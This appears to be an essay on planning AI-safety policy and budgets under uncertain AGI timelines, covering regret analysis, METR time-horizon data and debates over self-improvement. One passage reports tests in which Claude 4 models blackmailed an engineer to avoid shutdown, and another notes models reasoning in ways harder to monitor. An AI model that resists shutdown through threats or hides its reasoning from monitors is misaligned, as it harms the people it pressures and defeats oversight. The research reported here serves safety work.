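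| Choice | Regret if AGI arrives by 2035 | Regret if it doesn't | Worst regret | Average regret at 37.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the testing centre | $0 | $40 million | $40 million | $25 million |
| Don't build it | $760 million | $0 | $760 million | $285 million |
| Impose the restriction | $0 | $200 billion | $200 billion | $125 billion |
| Don't impose it | $300 billion | $0 | $300 billion | $112.5 billion |

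Choosing the option with the lowest average regret always gives the same answer as choosing the one with the highest expected value. Building the testing centre gives the planner both a smaller worst regret and a smaller average regret than not building it. Imposing the restriction also gives a smaller worst regret, but at a probability of 37.5% it gives a larger average regret than not imposing it.

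Minimax regret favours a precaution whenever C is less than e·L − C, or equivalently when C/(e·L) is less than one half. In a choice between acting and not acting, it therefore leads to the same decision as expected value with p set at 50%. The rule isn't neutral between the insiders and the researchers, because 50% is much closer to the insiders' 60% than to the researchers' 15%. It also ignores the probability of AGI, so it would lead to the same decision if that probability were one in a million.

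Minimax regret is also sensitive to side effects. If the restriction would do another $60 billion of harm by entrenching a few companies, its cost rises to $260 billion. The worst regret is then $260 billion for imposing the restriction and $240 billion for not imposing it, so the rule now favors not imposing it. A planner who uses the rule to avoid arguing about probabilities still has to argue about what the restriction would cost.

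## Which safety work to fund if methods may change

Doubts about current methods affect what a safety budget should buy as well as how big it should be. If AGI needs a method that nobody has invented yet, some of what researchers are learning about today's models will be useless by the time AGI arrives. Even so, a funder who trusts the 76% would probably be wrong to stop paying for work on today's models.

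### The case for working on current methods

Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want), made the best-known case for this work in 2016. He asked what would happen if researchers built AGI without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, which he called "prosaic" AGI. He put the chance of this at more than 10% and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

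One of Christiano's reasons was that people could start at once. Someone who studies an existing method can write code, run it and see what breaks, while someone who prepares for an unknown method has to guess what it will look like. He also estimated the most that researchers could lose by guessing. If the likeliest design has a 25% chance of being the right one, about a quarter of the work done on it now should turn out useful on average. Waiting to learn the right design would therefore make each hour at most four times as productive. He also expected any new method to reuse many current techniques, along with the problems they cause.

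His other main reason was time. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, and AGI that arrives early is more likely to come from existing methods. In the earlier made-up example, where current methods had a 62% chance of falling short, the chance of AGI by 2035 was 0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155 through a new method and 0.38 × 0.8 = 0.304 through current ones. If AGI arrives by 2035, there is therefore a 66% chance that current methods produced it. A planner can agree with the sceptical majority and still expect any AGI that arrives by 2035 to come from current methods.

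Some researchers thought that nobody could make prosaic AGI safe, and that people would first need a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that a claim that a problem can't be solved is very hard to get right, because it covers every solution anyone might find. (Expert verdicts on whole families of methods have the same weakness.) If the pessimists were right, it would still be worth finding out early, because the world would then have to rely on agreements not to build such systems. Safety researchers also can't easily switch to a safer method. A participant in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, an early debate about his research, described the alternative as "try to beat Google at building an AGI without using large-scale ML" (machine learning).

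### The case for preparing for something else

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks most of his colleagues are preparing for the wrong kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain eventually will. He cites the brain as evidence that such a method exists, since people used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets without anyone supplying the answers, though nobody yet knows how that design works.

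Byrnes expects this AI to arrive with very little warning. He guesses that getting to superintelligence from a system that looks irrelevant would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. Training might need only one gaming graphics card. If so, tens of thousands of people could do it. The developers might reach superintelligence before releasing anything. On this view, researchers have to solve the safety problem while the new method still looks unimportant.

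Byrnes also expects today's alignment techniques to fail on a brain-like system. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, and pick up people's ordinary decency along with it. Developers then use human feedback to favour the better behaviour already there. A brain-like system would get all its aims from a reward function, the piece of code that scores what it does, and nobody knows how to write one that would make such a system care about people. Byrnes is working on that problem, partly by studying how the human brain produces compassion.

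His case depends on a long chain of guesses, and he doesn't try to prove that language models will fall short. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. He also expects language models to remain a convenience for researchers, like a search engine, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of open mathematical problems that AI has already solved. If language models can solve such problems, they might also help find the missing method or make it safe.

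In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes makes a version of the argument that relies less on the claim that current methods will stall. He writes that either language models will keep depending on imitation and never reach superintelligence, or developers will change them so much that they pursue goals by any available means. In both cases, the good behaviour of today's models would be weak evidence about later systems. If he is right, a funder can't assume that work on current models will stay useful just because later methods have the same name.

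### How large a change

A new method may differ less from current ones than the method Byrnes describes. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that scaling a single model won't reach AGI, but that systems of cooperating agents can. They would count as sceptics of pure scaling, but their systems could be built from today's models, so most current safety work would carry over. Researchers would mainly have to add work on failures that arise when agents interact. One reply to *Foom & Doom 1* similarly suggests that developers could combine a brain-like method with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

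The blogger Scott Alexander compares AI methods to species that share ancestors. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* he argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, even if it drops the transformer. He also estimates how soon a replacement might come, from a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If the last advance of some size came T years ago, the chance of another within t years is

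t / (T + t).

The transformer is nine years old, which by a crude rule implies a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. The same rule gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within about five years, if deep learning is dated to 2010. The rule is based on one past event of each size.

### Looking inside the models

Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a neural network. Some of its results apply to only one model, because a map of one network's internal signals may not fit the next. The techniques for making these maps should still work if methods change, as long as the new system is also a neural network. Byrnes' brain-like AI would also be a form of machine learning, but its weights would keep changing while it ran, so any map of it would go out of date.

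Two leading interpretability teams have recently moved towards work that should be useful sooner. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why Google DeepMind's team was turning from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving practical problems. Anthropic's team now favours research that should help within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Research that helps this soon can be useful even if a later change of method makes it obsolete. By Alexander's rule, the chance of an advance as large as the transformer within 18 months is 1.5/10.5, or 14%.

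But short-term tools still have to work. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) changed the prompts given to models and had AI agents predict how the models' behaviour would change. Agents with tools for reading a model's internal signals did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

Safety techniques can also lose their value when the method hasn't changed much. Reasoning models gave developers a new way to catch bad behaviour, by reading the steps a model wrote out before it answered. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A funder who had funded only this technique would already be losing some of that investment.

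### Training methods

The best evidence on whether safety work transfers comes from the move from chatbots to agents. Most of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was on conversations without tool use. This had been enough for chatbots, but when researchers put the models in charge of a fictional company's email, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the most likely cause was a gap in the safety training. In situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

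They then tested which kinds of training would close the gap. On three tests of this type, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI behaved as it did, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A far smaller set of conversations, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, did equally well. These conversations included no tools and no threat to the AI, so lessons from chat did carry over to agents when the lessons included reasons.

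In other experiments, Anthropic similarly found that, after an added stage of training, training on simple one-turn conversations improved behaviour in complicated tasks with tools. Quintin Pope argued in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that new abilities usually fit well with existing alignment methods. The Claude results largely support this, though the old training data failed and researchers took months to find better data.

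An older technique remained useful after a bigger change in methods. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by having people choose the better of two short clips of their behavior. OpenAI later used the same idea to turn language models into ChatGPT, and it became central to this different kind of AI, as Christiano had hoped.

Byrnes can fairly reply that human feedback has much less to do in a language model than it would in his system. The newer results also depend on imitation. Kutasov and colleagues improved models' behaviour by training them on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories of admirable AIs, which changed what the models had learned from text. A system that never learned by imitating text would have no such learning for the stories to correct. Even for language models, the researchers have no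 systematic evidence on how these methods will work as models become more capable.

### Tests, security and law

Behavioural tests depend less on the method because they need only a system's inputs and outputs. The blackmail test would work on any AI that can read email and act on it. But the results might mean less. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning could fail to understand something during a test and work it out a week later. Testers would have to repeat the test throughout the system's use, and approval before release would be worth much less. Tests also lose value if developers train models on them. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on situations like those in the test, its score improved, but its behaviour on a separate audit did not.

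The value of security work depends on what it protects. Preventing the theft of a model's weights matters a lot while only a few companies can train the best models, but it would matter much less if anyone with a gaming computer could train an equivalent. Protecting hospitals, power grids and data centres from intrusion would help against any AI. Secure places to test a dangerous system would also stay useful through most changes in methods, but researchers would have to build them before they were needed.

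Laws also vary in how much they depend on the method. A rule that makes companies pay for the harm their AI causes applies whatever the method. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute would miss Byrnes' system, and it already fits current models badly, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it uses its compute. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Only the compute figures depend much on the method, but all of these measures rely on the next important system coming from a company that outsiders are already watching.

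### Splitting a budget

Suppose a funder has $100 million and considers two scenarios, one in which current methods produce AGI and one in which a new method does. The money can go to three kinds of work. The transfer rate is the share of a dollar's best possible value that survives in each scenario. These rates are guesses:

| Kind of work | If current methods suffice | If AGI needs a new method |
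|---|---|---|
| Current models (interpretability, training) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| General (tests, security, law) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Possible new methods | 0.1 | 0.7 |

General work gets only 0.6 because it limits the damage a bad system can do but doesn't make the system trustworthy. Work on new methods gets 0.7 at best because researchers may prepare for the wrong one.

Suppose also that each kind of work has diminishing returns, so that four times the money does twice the good. The best split then gives each kind a share proportional to the square of its average transfer rate. At a 50% chance of a new method, the averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Their squares are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16, so the split is $41 million, $41 million and $18 million. The table gives the split for other probabilities, rounded to the nearest million.

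| Chance that AGI needs a new method | Current models | General | New methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $63m | $32m | $4m |
| 35% | $53m | $37m | $10m |
| 50% | $41m | $41m | $18m |
| 65% | $28m | $43m | $29m |
| 80% | $16m | $44m | $41m |

General work always gets about a third to just under half of the money, so a funder can commit to it without settling the dispute over scaling. The other two shares change a great deal. Even at 20%, some spending on new methods is worthwhile, because the first few million dollars in a neglected field do the most good.

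Which row to use depends on the dates a funder cares about. In the earlier example, current methods had a 62% chance of falling short, which is close to the 65% row. But for AGI arriving by 2035, the chance that a new method produced it was only 34%, close to the 35% row. A funder who cares mainly about the next nine years should therefore spend about twice as much on current models as one who cares equally about all dates. Byrnes would object that a sudden new method leaves no time to catch up, so work on it has to start early even if that case is less likely.

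The AAAI survey makes little difference for the funder concerned with 2035. In the earlier example, without the survey, there was a 50% chance that current methods fall short and a 24% chance that any AGI built by 2035 would come from a new method. The survey raises the second figure to 34%, which moves about $7 million out of work on current models.

The guessed transfer rates matter more. If the new method were a mild change, like the systems Liao and colleagues describe, work on current models might keep 0.6 of its value instead of 0.2. At an 80% chance of a new method, that work would then get $40 million instead of $16 million. Byrnes' February argument would lower its share. If even successful language models had to change so much that work on today's versions kept only half its value, that work's share in the 35% row would fall from $53 million to $25 million. Better evidence on transfer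 would therefore help a funder more than another survey about scaling. Researchers could, for example, measure how well safety techniques developed on one generation of models work, unchanged, on the next.

Other people's spending can matter even more. AI companies already pay for a lot of work on current models because they need it to sell their products. Suppose they spend $100 million a year on it and nothing on general work or new methods, and an outside funder has another $100 million. At a 50% chance of a new method, the best split of the combined $200 million would give current models $82 million. The companies already spend more than that, so the funder should put nothing into current models, about $69 million into general work and $31 million into new methods. The funder would have good reason to leave current models to the companies even if Christiano was right about how much they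 matter.

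## What evidence should change the weight

The weights and transfer rates in these examples are guesses, so planners should expect to revise them. But people can read almost any news about AI as support for the view they already hold. Planners can guard against this by deciding in advance which results would change their minds, and by how much.

### Setting a trigger

A trigger is an observable event that planners decide in advance will change the plan. It needs an indicator, a date, the values that would surprise each side, an action and someone to check it. One possible indicator is the length of software task that AI can complete alone. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts METR's November 2026 figure at about one work week, doubling every 3.6 months. The figure would reach about 13 weeks by the end of 2027 at that rate, but would stay at one week if progress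 stopped. A planner could record that more than ten weeks would surprise the sceptics and less than two would surprise the insiders.

The table shows how a planner might record this and two other triggers, all for the end of 2027. The values are only illustrations.

| Indicator | Surprises sceptics | Surprises insiders | Action | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks AI completes alone | Over 10 work weeks | Under 2 | High: reconsider licensing. Low: move money towards new methods | An evaluator with unpublished tasks |
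| Research tasks of two to four hours that AI completes alone | Over 80% | Under 55% | High: bring forward company safeguards. Low: keep the current schedule | An auditor with access to company records |
| Experts' ratings of research plans | AI's plans do as well as people's | No AI plan is useful | High: expect missing ideas sooner. Low: expect them later | A panel that doesn't know who wrote which plan |

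Sarma and colleagues warn against letting such indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance, and they argue about its importance once AI reaches it. A more modest trigger could require officials to meet within 30 days and either take the planned action or publish their reasons for not doing so.

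It matters who checks the evidence, because companies can misjudge their own systems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk from automated research, and found that the company's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

### RAND's two examples in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make planners revise any plan that assumes AGI is far off. The first is AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and the second is AI automating more than half of AI research.

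The first hadn't clearly happened by late 2026. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer tasks to its tests. If the best models can do one week's work and the length doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach two weeks in March 2027. But this date is uncertain, because METR has to estimate how long people would take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that a systematic error in those human times could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. The best models may already have passed two weeks, or may not get there until July 2027. The doubling time is more reliable, and shifted by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

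Figures from inside the companies are much lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with forecasts based on METR's tests. One forecast gives the best model in September a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own work.

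Some of the gap between a week and 12 minutes arises because METR's headline figures usually require a model to succeed only half the time. The tasks also differ, since a test has to be self-contained, while an office job may depend on something nobody wrote down. "Multiweek projects" is therefore too vague for a trigger unless the planner also specifies the required success rate and where the tasks come from.

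Whether AI has automated half of AI research depends on whether one counts hours of work or decisions. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days' work for every day its researchers do. By that measure, agents do 75% of the work, and a planner who counts hours would say the trigger has been met. But the agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that people still set the company's priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A planner who counts decisions would therefore say the trigger is a long way off.

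It may be better to measure automation's effect on progress, because companies might need more automation just to maintain their current pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is one such measure, but it is imprecise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

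Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when overall AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already had (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later, which at the recent rate is long enough for the length of task that AI can complete to double.

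### Earlier announcements of a wall

Commentators have announced at least three times since 2022 that AI progress was stalling. In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued that deep learning was hitting a wall because larger networks were still unreliable and would need symbolic methods. He was right that reliability would remain a problem. Language models still invent facts, and developers now connect them to symbolic tools such as calculators and proof checkers. But overall progress didn't slow. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4% a year after Marcus's essay, mostly because of the kind of scaling he had doubted.

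In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. These reports were largely right about pre-training. OpenAI released the disappointing model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and figures Kaplan later published show that Anthropic's pre-training loss had hardly changed since the previous June. But AI as a whole was not stalling, because reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning were already becoming the main source of gains. OpenAI announced o3 less than six weeks after the Reuters story.

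The third announcement followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which disappointed many users after months of publicity. METR found that GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes half the time, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. The length of task that the best model could complete 80% of the time rose only from 20 to 25 minutes. One commenter in a forum thread on these results (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*) called the 80% figure strong evidence against the very fast growth in *AI 2027*, and doubted that any model would reach eight times that figure that year.

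The commenter was right about 2025. Eight times 25 minutes is 3 hours 20 minutes, and OpenAI's December model reached 55 minutes. But METR measured a model at just over three hours the following May. People who saw GPT-5 as a slowdown had compared it with their expectations instead of with the trend at the time. The gain from o3 took just under four months, which implies a doubling time of about six and a half months, slightly faster than the average since 2019.

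In 2022 and 2024, the sceptics identified a real weakness or slowdown in one source of gains, but other sources more than made up for it. When planners hear a new claim that progress is about to stall, they should ask whether another source is growing. Insiders can always promise that another source will turn up, so planners should give that promise weight only if the insiders name the source and say by when it should show results.

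### What a real stall would look like

If current methods stalled, scores on new tests that developers hadn't trained on would stop rising at several companies at once. A slowdown at only one company could instead come from a failed training run or the loss of key staff.

The first sign in METR's data would be a longer doubling time. Suppose planners don't trust a gap from the trend until it exceeds a factor of 2.3, the possible error in task lengths. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. If progress stopped completely, the gap would grow by one doubling every 3.6 months, so it would reach 2.3 after

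1.2 × 3.6 ≈ 4.3 months.

If progress only slowed to one doubling every seven months, it would take

1.2 / (1/3.6 − 1/7) ≈ 9 months.

One disappointing launch is not enough to show that progress has stopped or slowed. Planners would need time to check several companies, and outsiders see new models late. They could probably recognise a complete stop within a year, but a slowdown would probably take a year or more to recognise.

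Even a longer doubling time could mislead, because multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of AI's early progress on this measure was easier than it looked.

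A stall could also be partial, with gains confined to work that a computer can check. There is some evidence of this already. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI in METR's November update, and METR's staff judged none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a weakness, but one measurement can't show whether it is shrinking. If scores on such tasks were still flat after another year of rapid gains in programming, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

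The last sign is slowing revenue growth, which would probably appear before companies cancelled data centres if customers stopped finding new models more useful. So far, growth has sped up. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's had.

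### The dispute over self-improvement

Current methods could also improve fast for a while and then slow down because AI doesn't help enough with its own development. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes the most detailed recent case for this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He argues that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His reasons are that each further advance takes more resources, ideas become harder to find, and real research is messier than benchmarks.

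A simple version of the loop shows what this means. Suppose each unit of improvement leads, through AI's help with research, to r further units. If r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r).

If r would have to be five to ten times larger to reach 1, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop adds only 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened without it. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, so this is an argument against runaway growth more than a claim that methods will stall.

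METR's report on Anthropic, published six weeks later, is the best answer so far. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI had doubled the pace of progress, r in the simple version would be about one half, well above Naam's figure but still below 1. Cotra estimates how much AI must be multiplying researchers' labour. Compute growth hasn't sped up, so better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that, a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra warns that if this help keeps growing as models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

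Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts only part of that conclusion. The finding makes full automation of AI research look much closer, but it is weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. AI-assisted researchers have doubled the pace without running short of compute. This counts against the strictest views about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still slow the researchers later.

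*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for caution. Growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time each round of the loop takes falls quickly towards zero. If the first round took six months and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds would fit into a year. If every round took at least a month, they would not, but growth could still be faster than exponential, which may be fast enough to worry a safety planner.

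Naam replied in November with the data from OpenAI and Google. Critics have objected that Anthropic may be far ahead and that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. Neither objection can be settled until Anthropic publishes comparable figures.

This dispute affects planning mainly by changing n, the chance of AGI by 2035 if current methods fall short, because automated researchers might find whatever is missing. In the earlier example, with a 62% chance of falling short, n was 0.25 and the total chance of AGI by 2035 was 46%. If Naam's argument lowers n to 0.15, the total falls to 40%. If Cotra's argument raises n to 0.5, the total rises to 61%.

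### Updating on two results

The pooled forecast of a 37.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2035 can show how a planner should respond to news. On 5 November METR published a result that favours the insiders, and on 20 November it published one that favours the sceptics.

Suppose that in October a planner had put the chance that METR would find Anthropic's progress had doubled at 50% if AGI is coming by 2035, and at 30% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for that finding is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. The finding therefore raises the planner's odds of AGI by 2035 from 0.6 to 1.0, and the probability from 37.5% to 50%.

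Suppose the planner had also put the probability that METR's staff would find none of the AI-designed tests useful at 40% if AGI is coming by 2035, and 60% if it isn't. The ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so the odds of AGI by 2035 fall from 1.0 to 0.67, and the probability falls from 50% to 40%. The planner would have reached the same figure if the results had come in the opposite order.

The final figure depends on how much the planner trusts a heavily redacted report. If the first pair of probabilities had been 40% and 30%, the forecast would have risen only to 44% and then fallen to 35%, below its starting point. Planners should also adjust for what they already expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised by the doubling, but notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this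 year. Greenblatt therefore had more reason than Mowshowitz to change his forecast.

This calculation is valid only if the pooled forecasts predate November, because an insider who had read METR's report before forecasting would already have taken it into account.

A planner who acted on every result would also have changed course twice in two weeks. The $200 billion restriction, which has a threshold of 40%, looked justified at 50% and borderline at 40%. It is better to review expensive measures on fixed dates, such as once a quarter, unless a trigger is met first.

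### How triggers fail

People can undermine a trigger by changing the definition of AGI. Sceptics can decide that each new ability was never a sign of general intelligence, while a company can lower the standard until one of its products meets it. The plan should therefore define AGI and record the date of the definition. Planners who find a better definition can use it for later triggers, but should still judge earlier triggers by the original one.

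Old tests can also make progress look as if it has stopped. After GPT-4, many leading models clustered in the high 80s on MMLU. The test had become too easy to distinguish between them, so a chart of those scores looks like a plateau. To avoid this, the evaluator should replace a test well before the best score gets near the top, and run the old and new tests together for a while.

The most serious failure is a trigger that fires too late. Consider a precaution that takes a year to set up and must be working by the time task length reaches 20 weeks. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold during that year, so the trigger has to fire at two weeks. A precaution that takes four years to set up would need a trigger about 10,000 times shorter than 20 work weeks, which is less than five minutes of human work. AI passed that point years ago, so on this trend a planner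 who wants the four-year precaution has no reason to wait for a trigger.
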